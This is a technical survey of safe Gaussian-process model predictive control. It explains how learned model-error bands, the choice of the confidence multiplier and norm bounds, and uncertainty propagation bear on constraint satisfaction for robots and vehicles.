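# Gaussian-process model predictive control with safety guarantees, from regulation to reinforcement learning

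## The control problem, Gaussian processes and model predictive control

Gaussian-process model predictive control is a family of methods for controlling a machine whose physics is only partly known. The controller records how the machine responds, uses the data to learn a correction to the textbook model, and plans a short way ahead with the corrected model. Each learned prediction comes with an estimate of how far off it may be, which the controller uses to avoid forbidden states, such as a car hitting the wall beside a race track. Model predictive control (MPC) is an established technique. *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control* (Scampicchio, Arcari and colleagues, 2025) lists robotics, chemical reactors, building control and power electronics among its uses. Methods with safety guarantees must also keep the machine within its limits while the controller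 is still learning.

### The system and its limits

Time runs in steps. At step t the machine has a state x(t), a list of numbers that holds everything needed to predict what comes next, and the controller picks an input u(t). For a car on a track, the state could contain position, heading and speed, and the input the steering angle and the acceleration. The next state is

x(t+1) = h(x(t), u(t)) + g(x(t), u(t)).

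Here h is the prior model, which the designers can write down, and g is the model error. In the car, h might be the equations of a rigid body with ideal tyres, and g the additional effects of real tyres and the road surface. Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2018) use this split in *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration*, where h can be set to zero if nothing is known about the dynamics. They treat g as unknown but deterministic, so the same state and input always lead to the same next state, and only the measurements are noisy. Other work adds a random disturbance at every step.

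The constraints are a set X of allowed states and a set U of allowed inputs. For the car, X is the track and U is the physical range of the steering and the engine. Koller and colleagues assume both sets are polytopes, which are flat-sided regions defined by a list of linear inequalities.

A state inside X can still make a later constraint violation unavoidable. A car at 40 m/s that brakes at 8 m/s² needs 100 m to stop. If a barrier is 50 m ahead and there is no room to turn, the car has not yet violated a constraint, but no input can prevent a collision. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* that safety requires a set of states from which the controller can satisfy the constraints for all future time. The methods here start from a small set of this kind, such as states in which a car drives slowly in the middle of the lane.

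### Learning the model error

Let z = (x, u) denote a state and input. After n steps, the controller has visited z₁, …, zₙ. For each, it can subtract the prior model's prediction from the measured next state. The differences y₁, …, yₙ are noisy samples of g. The task is to estimate g everywhere else, with a reliable margin of error.

A Gaussian process (GP) is a probability distribution over functions, under which the function's values at any finite set of points are jointly Gaussian. Two choices fix it before any data arrive. One is a mean function, here zero. The other is the kernel k(z, z′), which gives the covariance between g(z) and g(z′), and so determines how much a measurement at one point reveals about another. The customary choice is the squared-exponential kernel,

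k(z, z′) = a · exp(−‖z − z′‖² / (2ℓ²)),

where a is the variance before any data and ℓ is a length scale. Points much closer together than ℓ have nearly the same model error; points several ℓ apart have almost nothing to do with each other.

Conditioning on the data gives a Gaussian at every z, with mean and variance

μₙ(z) = kₙ(z)ᵀ (Kₙ + λ²I)⁻¹ yₙ

σₙ²(z) = k(z, z) − kₙ(z)ᵀ (Kₙ + λ²I)⁻¹ kₙ(z).

Kₙ is the matrix of kernel values between all pairs of data points, and kₙ(z) is the column of kernel values between z and the data. The column yₙ holds the observed differences, λ² is the variance of the measurement noise, and I is the identity matrix. The mean is a weighted sum of the observed differences. The variance is the prior variance minus the part explained by the data. When the state has several components, practitioners usually fit a separate GP to each.

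With a prior variance of 1, a noise variance of 0.01 and a single observation, all the kernel values at the observed point equal 1, so σ² = 1 − 1/1.01 ≈ 0.0099, and σ drops from 1 to about 0.1. One length scale away, the kernel value is 0.61 and σ is still 0.80. Three length scales away, σ rounds to 1.00. A Gaussian process trained only on a car's slow laps therefore models slow laps well but provides little information about fast corners.

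With the kernel fixed, σ depends only on the locations of the data, not on the observed values yₙ. A controller can therefore compute in advance how much a planned measurement would reduce its uncertainty, and exploration methods rely on this.

A GP's predictions and error bands depend on its kernel. Schoellig and colleagues illustrate this with a car on bumpy ground, where they measure the ground's height everywhere except in one gap. A GP with well-fitted kernel settings gave appropriately wide error bands across the gap. With wrong settings, the predictions were biased and the bands too narrow. A simpler regression, built from periodic functions that matched the true terrain, predicted well even inside the gap, so knowing the correct structure can help more than using a flexible model. In practice, engineers choose the settings that make the observed data most probable. Scampicchio and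 colleagues warn that this optimisation can stop at a poor local solution.

So σ alone guarantees nothing, and to get a guarantee one multiplies it by a factor β. *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* (2026) states the standard result that the band μ ± βσ contains the true function with high probability if the kernel and β are appropriate.

### Planning a few steps ahead

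MPC turns a model into a controller by repeating a short routine:

1. Measure the current state.
2. Find a sequence of T inputs that minimises a cost, summed over the predicted states, while every predicted state stays in X and every input in U.
3. Apply the first input of the sequence.
4. Discard the rest, measure the new state and plan again.

The number T is the horizon. Replanning matters because prediction errors build up over time. The car is never exactly where the last plan put it, so each new plan starts from its actual position. Berkenkamp (2019), in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, points to another advantage, which is that the constraints enter the optimisation explicitly. The weakness is that each plan covers only T steps. A plan that satisfies the constraints for ten steps may leave the car unable to satisfy them at the eleventh, so designers usually add a condition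 on where the plan must end.

MPC can treat model error in three broad ways. Nominal MPC plans as if the model were exact. Robust MPC assumes that the error lies in a known bounded set and requires the plan to satisfy the constraints for every error in that set. Stochastic MPC treats the error as random, minimises the expected cost and allows the constraints to be violated with a small chosen probability. Scampicchio and colleagues consider robust MPC prone to excessive caution, because it prepares for the worst case, and stochastic MPC less conservative. A GP suits stochastic MPC when it is read as a probability distribution, and robust MPC when it is read as a band of width βσ on each side of the mean.

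Schoellig and colleagues extend their terrain example to a working controller. The car must reach a target without exceeding a speed of 0.6, and the planner keeps the predicted speed plus β standard deviations below that limit. With β = 0, the car broke the limit. Raising β to 2 reduced the violations, but the car performed worse on its task. Adding training data from the unmeasured stretch of road then improved performance at β = 2, and the car still kept to the limit. This is a toy problem, but throughout the subject, caution reduces performance and more data recovers some of it.

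### What counts as safe

Koller and colleagues call a controller δ-safe if

Pr[x(t) ∈ X and u(t) ∈ U for all t] ≥ 1 − δ.

Because "for all t" is inside the probability, the condition limits the chance that the system ever breaks a constraint, however long it runs. Much of stochastic MPC uses a weaker condition, in which the probability of a violation at each step is at most δ.

A small risk per step can become a large risk over a whole run. If the risk of failure is 1% per step and the steps are independent, the chance of 500 steps without a failure is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. Real errors are not independent, since a model that is wrong in one corner will be wrong there on every lap, so the true figure could be far better. If all the failures fell in the same runs, 99% of runs would have none. A per-step limit alone therefore does not determine the risk over a run. Guaranteeing 99% over 500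 steps without knowing how the failures cluster would require cutting the risk to 0.002% per step, and for an unlimited run no fixed per-step risk above zero is small enough.

A guarantee for all time is possible because g is a single fixed function, and the probability that it leaves the band anywhere is at most δ. If g stays inside the band, a controller that satisfies the constraints for every function in the band keeps the system safe forever. The risk is that the band does not contain g, and this risk does not grow with the number of steps. Scampicchio and colleagues call this approach "robust-in-probability". Its drawback is that the controller must guard against every function in the band, including many that are very unlikely.

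Reinforcement learning often uses a third notion of safety, which limits the expected total penalty for violations. Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2019) object in *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning* that a limit on an average still permits large and frequent violations. Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025) add in *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* that such methods typically ensure safety only for the final policy, not during learning.

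None of these definitions covers harm that the constraints omit. Berkenkamp distinguishes between unsafe behaviour caused by an unknown environment and unsafe behaviour caused by a badly specified objective, and addresses only the first, as the more tractable problem.

### Regulation, identification and reward

The same machinery serves three different tasks, and they put different strains on safety.

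Regulation means bringing the state to a set point and holding it there, as when a car keeps to the lane centre at constant speed. The classical requirement is stability, which means that a state that starts near the set point stays near it and, in the stronger version, converges to it. Stability and constraint satisfaction are separate properties. A car can cross the kerb before converging to the lane centre, and a car that laps the track indefinitely may stay on the track without converging to any set point.

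Identification means learning g itself. A natural rule is to choose the states and inputs where σ is largest, because measurements there are the most informative. The MPC objective then rewards information instead of closeness to a target.

Reward maximisation is the task of reinforcement learning (RL). An agent receives a reward r(x, u) at each step, or equivalently pays a cost, and seeks a policy, a rule from states to inputs, that maximises the expected sum

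r(x(0), u(0)) + γ r(x(1), u(1)) + γ² r(x(2), u(2)) + …

with a discount factor γ below 1. For a racing car the reward could be progress along the track. Model-free RL improves the policy directly from trial and error and, as Schoellig and colleagues note, typically needs very large amounts of data and offers no safety guarantee of its own. Model-based RL fits a model to the observed transitions and uses it to choose or improve actions, which usually takes fewer trials. One version plans afresh with the model at every decision, and this is in effect MPC with a learned model. The two traditions still differ in aim. MPC optimises a finite stretch of trajectory with a model specified beforehand, whereas RL seeks the best behaviour over an unlimited future in a system it does not yet know.

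Exploration makes safety harder to ensure. A regulator collects data around the set point, which is where it needs accurate predictions. An agent searching for reward or information has to visit unfamiliar states, where σ is large and its predictions are least reliable. Standard RL methods often explore by choosing some actions at random, which Berkenkamp observes is likely to violate a safety requirement eventually. Another common strategy, optimism, acts as if uncertain outcomes will turn out well, which helps the agent learn quickly but is unsafe near obstacles.

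Berkenkamp's alternative is a flying robot that begins by hovering. Once it has gathered data on that simple task, it flies slowly enough to stop whenever it detects an obstacle, and only later does it fly fast. The order of these tasks depends on what the robot can already predict. Safety need not slow learning. Schoellig and colleagues trained an agent to swing up a pole on a moving cart, with a filter that corrected any action about to take the cart out of its permitted range. The filtered agent kept the cart within that range and reached high rewards in fewer interactions than the unfiltered one. This is a single simulated example, but the result is plausible because a crash ends a trial and prevents the agent from collecting more data from it.

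### The line of work in time

Learning-based control grew into a distinct field over the past decade. Schoellig and colleagues count 182 papers in the sessions that one control conference has dedicated to it since 2016. Controllers that combined GPs with MPC already existed by 2018. Koller and colleagues judged that those with probabilistic constraints often worked in practice but lacked theoretical safety guarantees because they relied on approximate predictions. Their 2018 algorithm, SafeMPC, addressed this gap by keeping, at every step, a plan that leads back to a known safe region with high probability. The 2019 paper added a reward and a second plan for performance.

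It remained unclear whether such a controller would ever learn enough to act well. Most safe methods with exploration guarantees relied on resetting the system between trials, which is impossible for a car in the middle of a race. In 2025, Prajapat and colleagues removed the resets and proved that their algorithm comes close to the best safe performance in finite time, under assumptions about the smoothness of the dynamics and the size of the noise. Related work includes *A robust and adaptive MPC formulation for Gaussian process models* (2025) and *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

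## Bounding the error of the learned model

The band μ ± βσ helps a safe controller only if one multiplier β works at every input and after every update. The GP's own probability statement is much weaker. If g were a random draw from the GP, its value at any single input would lie within two standard deviations of the mean with a probability of about 95%. A controller, however, checks many inputs at every step, and it picks them using the same data that shaped the band. It needs

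Pr[ |g(z) − μₙ(z)| ≤ βₙ σₙ(z) for all z and all n ] ≥ 1 − δ.

The band applies to a single prediction step. Predicting further ahead requires propagating it from one uncertain state to the next. Koller and colleagues need a slightly weaker condition, because their planner evaluates the band at only finitely many inputs per step.

Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) stress in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* that this probability is over the data. If engineers repeated the whole data collection many times on the same car, g would leave the band somewhere, at some time, in at most a fraction δ of the repetitions.

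### The norm assumption

No finite data set can support such a statement about an arbitrary function, since g could have a spike between two measurements. The theory therefore restricts g to functions assembled from the kernel,

f(z) = α₁ k(z, z₁) + α₂ k(z, z₂) + …,

with any centres zᵢ and weights αᵢ. These sums and their limits form the reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS) of the kernel. Each function in it has a norm, given for a finite sum by

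‖f‖² = Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢ αⱼ k(zᵢ, zⱼ).

The norm measures a function's complexity and increases with both the function's height and how sharply it turns. With a squared-exponential kernel and a prior variance of 1, the smallest-norm function that equals +1 at one point and −1 at another has a norm of 1.4 if the points are three length scales apart. The norm rises to 4.1 at half a length scale and 20 at a tenth, and it would be infinite for a function that jumped from one value to the other.

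The central assumption is that ‖g‖ ≤ B for a known number B. Even before any data arrive, this implies that the magnitude of g never exceeds B if the prior variance is 1. If the kernel is continuously differentiable, g is also Lipschitz continuous, meaning that there is a limit to how fast it can change between inputs.

Most of the difficulty with this assumption lies in knowing B, the bound on the function's RKHS norm. Membership in the RKHS is the milder requirement. Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) note in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* that many kernels can approximate functions outside their space as closely as desired. But a close approximation to a sharp-edged function, such as the force on a wheel that meets a kerb, may have a very large norm.

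### Where the multiplier comes from

The proof in *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression* (Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe, 2021) splits the error of the GP mean into two parts. Even without noise, the mean can differ from g between measurements, by at most ‖g‖σ. Noise shifts the mean further, by at most σ/λ times a number that depends on the noise and the kernel matrix. Both bounds are multiples of σ, so a single multiplier suffices. This multiplier has the form B plus a noise term, and the published versions differ in how they bound the noise term.

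All three versions discussed here assume that the noise is R-sub-Gaussian given the past. Roughly, this means that it has zero mean and that large values are no more likely than under a Gaussian with standard deviation R. Any zero-mean noise that never exceeds R in magnitude satisfies this assumption. The designer chooses the value of λ in the GP formulas, and it need not equal R.

The log-determinant form goes back to the doctoral thesis of Yasin Abbasi-Yadkori:

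βₙ = B + (R/λ) √( ln det(I + Kₙ/λ²) + 2 ln(1/δ) ).

Prajapat and colleagues use it with λ equal to the noise level, so that R/λ is 1, and write the multiplier as √β. They also divide δ by the number of state components, because the failure probabilities of the separate GPs can add up.

Half the log-determinant is the mutual information between the measurements and g, a measure of how much the data reveal about g. With a noise variance of 0.01, 100 measurements at the same input give a log-determinant of 9.2, while 100 measurements many length scales apart give 461. More information raises the multiplier β because σ falls as the data come in, and there are more places where noise could have pushed the mean off by several of these smaller σ. Usually σ falls faster than β rises, but at a particular input the new band can extend outside the old one. Since the guarantee covers all n at once, a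 controller may intersect the bands of successive models.

Koller and colleagues use the information-capacity form,

βₙ = B + 4λ √( γₙ + 1 + ln(1/δ) ),

where λ is also the noise level. The information capacity γₙ is the largest amount of information that any n measurements could carry, wherever the controller took them. It therefore depends on the kernel and on n, but not on the data actually collected. This makes it useful in proofs about the future, since for many common kernels γₙ grows more slowly than n. For running a controller it is awkward. Computing γₙ exactly is NP-hard, although Koller and colleagues point out that a greedy method can over-approximate it with bounded error.

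The information-capacity form is also looser. With a noise level of 1, B = 2, δ = 0.05 and a log-determinant of 20, the log-determinant form gives 7.1 for a single output. The capacity γₙ must be at least half the log-determinant, so it is at least 10, and the information-capacity form gives at least 17. Much of this gap comes from the constant 4. A later version by Chowdhury and Gopalan, which Fiedler and colleagues describe as the most common in safe optimisation, replaces the 4 with √2 and gives 7.3 when γₙ is 10.

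The versions are harder to compare when the noise is small, because Chowdhury and Gopalan's result requires the GP's noise variance to be at least 1. Below that, the noise term has to be divided by λ, as in the log-determinant form. Koller and colleagues state their lemma without this condition, so the log-determinant form is safer for precise sensors.

The third version, by Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe, is the one that *A robust and adaptive MPC formulation for Gaussian process models* adopts:

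βₙ = B + (R/λ) √( ln det( (m/λ²) Kₙ + m I ) + 2 ln(1/δ) ), with m = max(1, λ²).

If λ is at most 1, m is 1 and the expression equals the log-determinant form. If λ is greater than 1, the expression is larger than that form. The version first printed in 2021 lacked the division by λ, and a corrected version later appeared online. The omission matters most for precise sensors. For example, with R and λ both 0.1, the uncorrected noise term is too small by at least a factor of ten.

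### A worked case, and what experiments use

Consider a system with four state components, B = 2 for each, a log-determinant of 20, δ = 0.05 and λ equal to the noise level. The log-determinant form gives

β = 2 + √(20 + 2 ln(4/0.05)) = 2 + √28.8 ≈ 7.4.

In this formula, a stricter safety requirement raises β less than greater uncertainty about g does. Cutting δ from 0.05 to 0.001 raises β only to 8.0, while doubling the log-determinant raises it to 9.0 and doubling B raises it to 9.4. A log-determinant of 20 is modest, since five well-separated measurements with a noise variance of 0.01 already exceed it.

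Experiments use much smaller values of β. Koller and colleagues fix β at 2. *A robust and adaptive MPC formulation for Gaussian process models* proves its guarantees with the corrected formula but assumes β = 3 for its simulated quadrotor. The band for β = 7.4 would be 3.7 times as wide as the band for β = 2 and about 2.5 times as wide as the band for β = 3. If the band is wide enough, the controller may find no admissible plan.

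At δ = 0.05, β = 2 is too small for the bound, whatever the value of B. With R = λ and a single output, the noise term alone is at least √(2 ln 20) ≈ 2.4, even if the log-determinant is zero. Keeping β constant also leaves out the growth of the theoretical multiplier as data accumulate. Fiedler and colleagues, who name Koller's 2018 paper among their examples, conclude that such choices may work in practice but lose every guarantee that depends on the bound, including constraint satisfaction.

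The proofs still apply if g lies within 2σ of the mean throughout the run, but the designer has not derived the probability that it does, so the δ in the theorem no longer applies to the experiment. This practice is widespread. SafeOpt, a well-known algorithm that tunes a controller on the real machine while avoiding settings that perform below a safety threshold, relies on the same kind of band. In 2024 Fiedler and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, every implementation of SafeOpt and its variants had used a heuristic in place of a valid bound.

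Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe ran the most direct test of whether the small multiplier fails in practice or only in theory. They generated 50 functions of norm 2 on the interval from −1 to 1. For each function they drew 10,000 data sets of 50 noisy samples, fitted a GP to each set and checked whether the band contained the function at all 1,000 points of a grid. With multipliers from their formula, which ranged from 4.2 for δ = 0.1 to 4.9 for δ = 0.0001 under the squared-exponential kernel, they found no violations. These values fit the uncorrected formula. The corrected formula gives larger multipliers, so the band would have been safe by an even wider margin.

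They then lowered the multiplier β in steps from the theoretical value for δ = 0.01 towards 2. With the squared-exponential kernel, values close to 2 failed far more than 1% of the time on the worst functions. With the Matérn kernel, which describes rougher functions, β = 2 produced no violations. The theoretical multiplier was therefore larger than necessary in these tests, but 2 was sometimes too low.

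The outcome also depended on the method used to generate the test functions. One method produced sharper turns than another at the same norm, and it led to more frequent violations. A bound that looks loose on one family of test functions may be nearly tight on another, which is a problem for anyone who wants to shrink β based on simulations.

### Choosing B and the kernel

The hard part of using the formula is choosing B, the upper bound on the unknown function's RKHS norm. Data alone give only a lower bound. Designers can compute the norm of the GP mean, which is itself in the RKHS, but infinitely many rougher functions fit the same points equally well. *A robust and adaptive MPC formulation for Gaussian process models* suggests estimating a lower bound on the norm from data and adding a suitable margin. In a tutorial example, Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe use B = 3 for a function whose norm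 they know to be 2. An engineer working with a real car has no way to know how large the margin should be.

In 2021, Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe hoped that domain knowledge could supply B, but left the method to future work. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) reported no known way to derive B from what engineers typically know about a system. It cites numerical experiments in which significant safety violations occurred when B was too small.

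Tokmak and colleagues try to estimate B with a statistical guarantee. After each measurement, their algorithm generates m random functions from the RKHS that fit the data up to noise. It then sets B to the largest of their norms or one close to it. A neural network supplies a second estimate, which can only raise the value. The theorem states that, with confidence 1 − κ, B is large enough with probability at least 1 − γ. For γ = 0.05 and κ = 0.01, the theorem requires about 130 random functions. The band then holds with probability (1 − γ)(1 − δ).

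The guarantee rests on the strong assumption that the norm of the true function comes from the same distribution as the norms of the random ones. Real tyre forces are not drawn from a designer's random generator, so the method replaces a guess about B with a guess about a distribution. This may still be the better guess, because the random functions adapt to the data. In tests on simulated robots and a real inverted pendulum, the method reportedly performed better and more safely than SafeOpt. Those tests involved tuning controllers, though, and a dynamics model usually has more inputs and several outputs.

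Setting B too small is more dangerous than setting it too large, because g can then leave the band and the controller may take an unsafe action while its own checks still pass. An overly large B makes the controller explore too cautiously or stop exploring early. Another response is to drop B from the safety argument, as Fiedler and colleagues do for controller tuning with LoSBO, an algorithm whose safety depends on a known limit on how fast the function can change. That limit also needs to be right, but engineers can relate a maximum slope to physical quantities more easily than they can a norm.

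The kernel raises a similar problem. The theorems assume it is given, but in practice designers fit its length scale to the data, often repeatedly. Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe call how to include this fitting in the guarantee an important open question. For the squared-exponential kernel, they show that a GP with too short a length scale still covers the true function, whereas one with too long a length scale may not. This is because every function in the RKHS of a long length scale also belongs to the RKHS of a shorter one.

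They conclude that the bound then holds unchanged, which is slightly too strong, because the norm of the same function can grow under the shorter length scale. In d dimensions, it can grow by a factor of up to the ratio of the two length scales raised to the power d/2. For length scales of 0.5 and 0.2, this factor is at most 1.6 in one dimension but can reach 15.6 in six. A dynamics model with many inputs therefore also needs a larger B when the length scale is chosen cautiously.

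A length scale that is too long is worse, because it makes both σ and the log-determinant too small, and each of these narrows the band. In the experiment that tested this, the true functions had a length scale of 0.2 and the GP assumed 0.5. At δ = 0.01, 6 of the 50 functions left the band in more than the permitted 1% of data sets. At δ = 0.0001, the number rose to 13. The corrected, larger multipliers might have prevented some of these failures. With the length scales swapped, no function failed this way.

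Fiedler and colleagues also derive a band that tolerates a wrong kernel, provided the designer can bound the largest difference between the assumed kernel and the true one. It had no violations in the same test, but its average width was about 95, for functions that cannot exceed 2 in magnitude. B alone gives a far narrower band, so at present the result is a proof of principle.

### Checking the band against new data

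Users can catch some of these failures by fitting the GP to part of the recorded transitions and comparing its predictions with the rest. The measurements include noise, so the predicted standard deviation of a residual is √(σ² + λ²). If the model is well calibrated and the noise is Gaussian, about 5% of the residuals should exceed twice this value in magnitude. A much larger share suggests that the length scale is too long or the noise level is underestimated. If the noise has a hard limit, a single residual larger than βσ plus that limit disproves the error band.

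Consecutive transitions of a car are nearly identical, so a random split puts near-copies of the training points in the test set. Holding out whole laps is a better test, and holding out the fastest laps is better still, because a safe controller relies on σ mainly where it has little data.

Passing the test does not establish the theorem's claim that there are no violations anywhere. If 300 independent held-out transitions all fall inside the band, the true share of violations could still be around 1%. Where σ is much smaller than the noise, the test provides almost no information about the band. With λ = 0.1 and σ = 0.01, for example, an error of ten standard deviations in the mean looks like ordinary noise. Checking the claim for all inputs at once requires many repetitions with a known g, as in the experiments of Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe, which is possible only in simulation.

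### Bounds without a noise distribution

Every multiplier so far requires the noise to have zero mean given the past. A miscalibrated speed sensor or a steady crosswind violates this condition because it repeatedly pushes the measurement errors in the same direction. *Optimal kernel regression bounds under energy-bounded noise* (Lahr, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) needs no probability distribution for the noise. It assumes only that ‖g‖ ≤ B and that the squared noise values sum to at most a known energy E, so the noise may be biased or correlated.

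The upper bound on g(z) is then the smallest value, over all λ > 0, of

μ_λ(z) + β_λ σ_λ(z), with β_λ² = B² + E/λ² − yᵀ(K + λ²I)⁻¹y.

The subscripts indicate that the GP's noise setting λ is now a free variable, chosen separately for each input. The lower bound is analogous. Lahr and colleagues prove that this band is tight, meaning that no narrower one is valid for every function and noise sequence that satisfy the assumptions and match the data. Every λ gives a valid bound, so a controller that runs out of time can stop searching for the best λ and remain safe. The formula also provides a check on B. If β_λ² is negative for any λ, no function of norm B fits the data within the noise budget, so at least one of the assumptions is false.

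Lahr and colleagues compared this band with the log-determinant bound at 99% probability, using random functions of norm 1, noise of at most 0.01 per measurement and between 1 and 1,000 data points. The new band was significantly narrower with few data, but after a certain number of points it stopped improving, while the probabilistic band kept shrinking. The new band stops improving because its energy budget grows with the data. For 100 points the budget is 0.01, which allows a single measurement an error of 0.1, ten times the real limit. Averaging does not help either, because the assumptions allow all the errors to have the same sign. The probabilistic band relies on errors averaging out, so it shrinks around the wrong value if the noise is biased.

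If each noise value has its own hard limit, a tighter bound exists. Lahr and colleagues credit the optimal band for this case to Scharnhorst and colleagues (2023). That band matches Lahr and colleagues' own for one data point and is narrower for more. Evaluating it at one input requires solving an optimisation problem that grows with the number of data points. The solver must finish, because an unfinished solution is not a valid bound. This is a serious drawback for MPC, where the planner evaluates its model many times within a fraction of a second. Earlier formulas for the same kind of noise are quick to compute but looser.

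These deterministic bounds suit a controller that starts with little data and noise of uncertain origin. They still depend on B and on the kernel, which Lahr and colleagues list as a limitation. Their method also requires all measured inputs to be distinct, so it cannot yet use repeated measurements at the same state and input.

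## Approximate Gaussian predictions and their record on real vehicles

From the second step of a plan onwards, the state is a prediction, so the controller has to evaluate the GP at an uncertain input. Treating every future state as Gaussian and keeping only its mean and covariance matrix takes the least computation. The covariance matrix holds the variance of each state component and how the components vary together.

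Designers could avoid repeated predictions by fitting a separate GP for each number of steps ahead. Scampicchio and colleagues note that each model gives an exact Gaussian prediction, but its input must include the whole sequence of controls up to that step. For a car with steering and throttle, the model for step 30 would have 60 control inputs as well as the state, and would need far more data. Most GP-based MPC therefore applies a one-step model repeatedly.

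### Propagating a mean and a covariance

Suppose the state x has probability density p(x) and the controller applies the input u. For one state component, the density of the model error is then

p(g) = ∫ N(g; μₙ(x, u), σₙ²(x, u)) p(x) dx,

where N(g; μ, σ²) is the Gaussian density with mean μ and variance σ². The integral mixes Gaussians with different means and widths, and the mixture is generally not Gaussian even if p(x) is. Air drag, for example, grows with the square of speed, so a symmetric spread of speeds produces a lopsided spread of drag forces. The integral usually has no closed form, and the next step would have to start from its result. In an example by Scampicchio and colleagues, a GP fitted to 15 points turns a Gaussian input into an output distribution with two peaks, which no single Gaussian can represent.

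Hewing, Kabzan and Zeilinger (2017), in *Cautious Model Predictive Control using Gaussian Process Regression*, replace the true distribution at each step with a Gaussian of mean m(t) and covariance Σ(t). In the version they use in their experiments, they linearise the prior model and the GP mean around m(t). For a fixed sequence of inputs this gives

m(t+1) = h(m(t), u(t)) + μₙ(m(t), u(t))

Σ(t+1) = A(t) Σ(t) A(t)ᵀ + S(t) + W.

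The matrix A(t) contains the derivatives of h + μₙ with respect to the state, S(t) has the GP variances σₙ² on its diagonal, and W is the covariance of any random disturbance. The recursion starts from the measured state with Σ(0) = 0.

The first term of the covariance update describes how the dynamics stretch or shrink the existing uncertainty. In a model whose only state is a car's speed, suppose the current speed has a standard deviation of 0.3 m/s, the GP prediction 0.1 m/s and the disturbance 0.05 m/s. After one step, the standard deviation of the speed is 0.29 m/s if A is 0.9 and 0.35 m/s if A is 1.1.

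A cruder method evaluates the GP at m(t) and leaves its derivative out of A. If h predicts a constant speed and g is drag, this method overestimates the spread because it doesn't account for drag slowing a faster car more. It underestimates the spread when g amplifies deviations. The predicted spread can also grow quickly when a plan fixes its inputs, because such a plan ignores the controller's future corrections. Hewing and colleagues therefore let the predicted input include a linear correction towards the mean, which changes A and can slow this growth.

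Moment matching avoids linearising the GP. For a Gaussian input and the squared-exponential kernel, the mean and variance of g have closed-form expressions. The variance is the average of σₙ² plus the variance of μₙ, both taken over the input distribution. These values are exact for one step, but the next step starts from a Gaussian that only approximates the true distribution. Sigma-point methods, a compromise between linearisation and moment matching, pass a few chosen states through the GP mean and compute the mean and spread of the results.

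### From a covariance to a safety margin

Consider a constraint of the form aᵀx ≤ b, such as a limit on the car's distance from the lane centre. If x(t) is Gaussian, the probability of a violation stays below a chosen level when

aᵀm(t) ≤ b − q √(aᵀΣ(t)a).

The square root is the standard deviation of the constrained quantity. The factor q is set so that a Gaussian variable lies more than q standard deviations above its mean with exactly the permitted probability. For a permitted probability of 2.28%, q is 2. If the edge of the lane is 1.5 m from the centre and the standard deviation is 0.2 m, the predicted mean must stay within 1.1 m of the centre.

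Under this model, lowering the permitted probability to 0.1% raises q only to 3.1 and still leaves 0.88 m, because a Gaussian has thin tails. Designers who doubt that the distribution is Gaussian can use Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution with the given mean and variance. Its one-sided form requires q = 6.6 for the original 2.28% and leaves less than 0.2 m. Scampicchio and colleagues call this option very conservative, and it still requires the correct variance.

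The designer can divide the permitted probability of violation among several constraints. Ten constraints that share a 5% limit get 0.5% each, which gives q = 2.6. This is overly cautious when many constraints are similar, so Hewing and colleagues suggest limiting the risk of each one separately.

One test of the method used a simulated underwater vehicle that had to change its pitch angle without dropping more than 10° below the target. The controller planned 35 steps of 0.1 s and started without data on the vehicle's nonlinear friction. It added a measurement every five steps and kept the latest 30. Its early plans had wide uncertainty bands, so it kept a margin from the pitch limit near the end of the horizon. A linear MPC without the GP or the margins broke the limit when the target angle changed.

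### One unknown function, evaluated many times

The function g is fixed, so a controller that underestimates it now will probably underestimate it again at a similar state a moment later. But the covariance update adds the GP variance at every step as if g were a new random draw each time.

The simplest case is an integrator, x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) + g, where g is a constant, unknown offset with a standard deviation of 0.02. For example, x could be the position of a drone in a steady crosswind. The recursion adds 0.02² = 0.0004 to the variance at each step, so after 25 steps the predicted variance is 0.01 and the standard deviation is 0.1. But the true position after 25 steps contains the same offset 25 times, so its standard deviation is 25 × 0.02 = 0.5.

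This system is linear and every distribution is Gaussian, so linearisation causes no error, and moment matching gives the same incorrect standard deviation of 0.1. The independence assumption alone makes the predicted standard deviation too small by a factor of five, the square root of the number of steps. A planner with q = 2 would keep the mean 0.2 below the limit at step 25, for a predicted violation risk of 2.28%. That margin is only 0.4 true standard deviations, so the actual risk is about 34%.

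Hewing, Arcari and colleagues (2019), in *On Simulation and Trajectory Prediction with Gaussian Process Dynamics*, describe the mistake using the joint covariance matrix of g at all the predicted states. The independence assumption keeps the diagonal blocks of this matrix and sets the rest to zero. For the integrator, the matrix has 25 × 25 = 625 entries, all equal to 0.0004. They sum to 0.25, the correct variance, whereas the diagonal alone sums to 0.01.

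They also simulated 20,000 trajectories of x(t+1) = 0.95 x(t) + θ + noise, once with an offset θ that stayed constant along each trajectory and once with a new offset at every step. The constant offset produced a much wider spread. In the long run, the standard deviation it adds to the state is 20 times that of θ, compared with 3.2 times for the redrawn offset. So the problem remains even in a stable system, where old errors fade.

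According to *Prediction with Approximated Gaussian Process Dynamical Models* (2020), once a trajectory has passed through a state, the value of g there acts like an additional noise-free training point for all later steps, so the next state depends on the whole predicted past as well as on the current state. Ridderbusch, Ober-Blöbaum and Goulart (2022), in *The Past Does Matter*, conclude that earlier work on propagation "incorrectly included an independence assumption".

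The size of the error depends on how far the state moves between steps. If successive states lie several length scales apart, the values of g are nearly unrelated and the assumption does little harm. A fast vehicle's state usually changes little in the 20 ms between control steps, so the values of g are strongly correlated and the error is larger. Shorter steps make the error worse. Halving the integrator's step length halves the offset per step to 0.01 and doubles the number of steps to 50. The calculation that assumes independence then gives 0.07, while the correct value is still 0.5.

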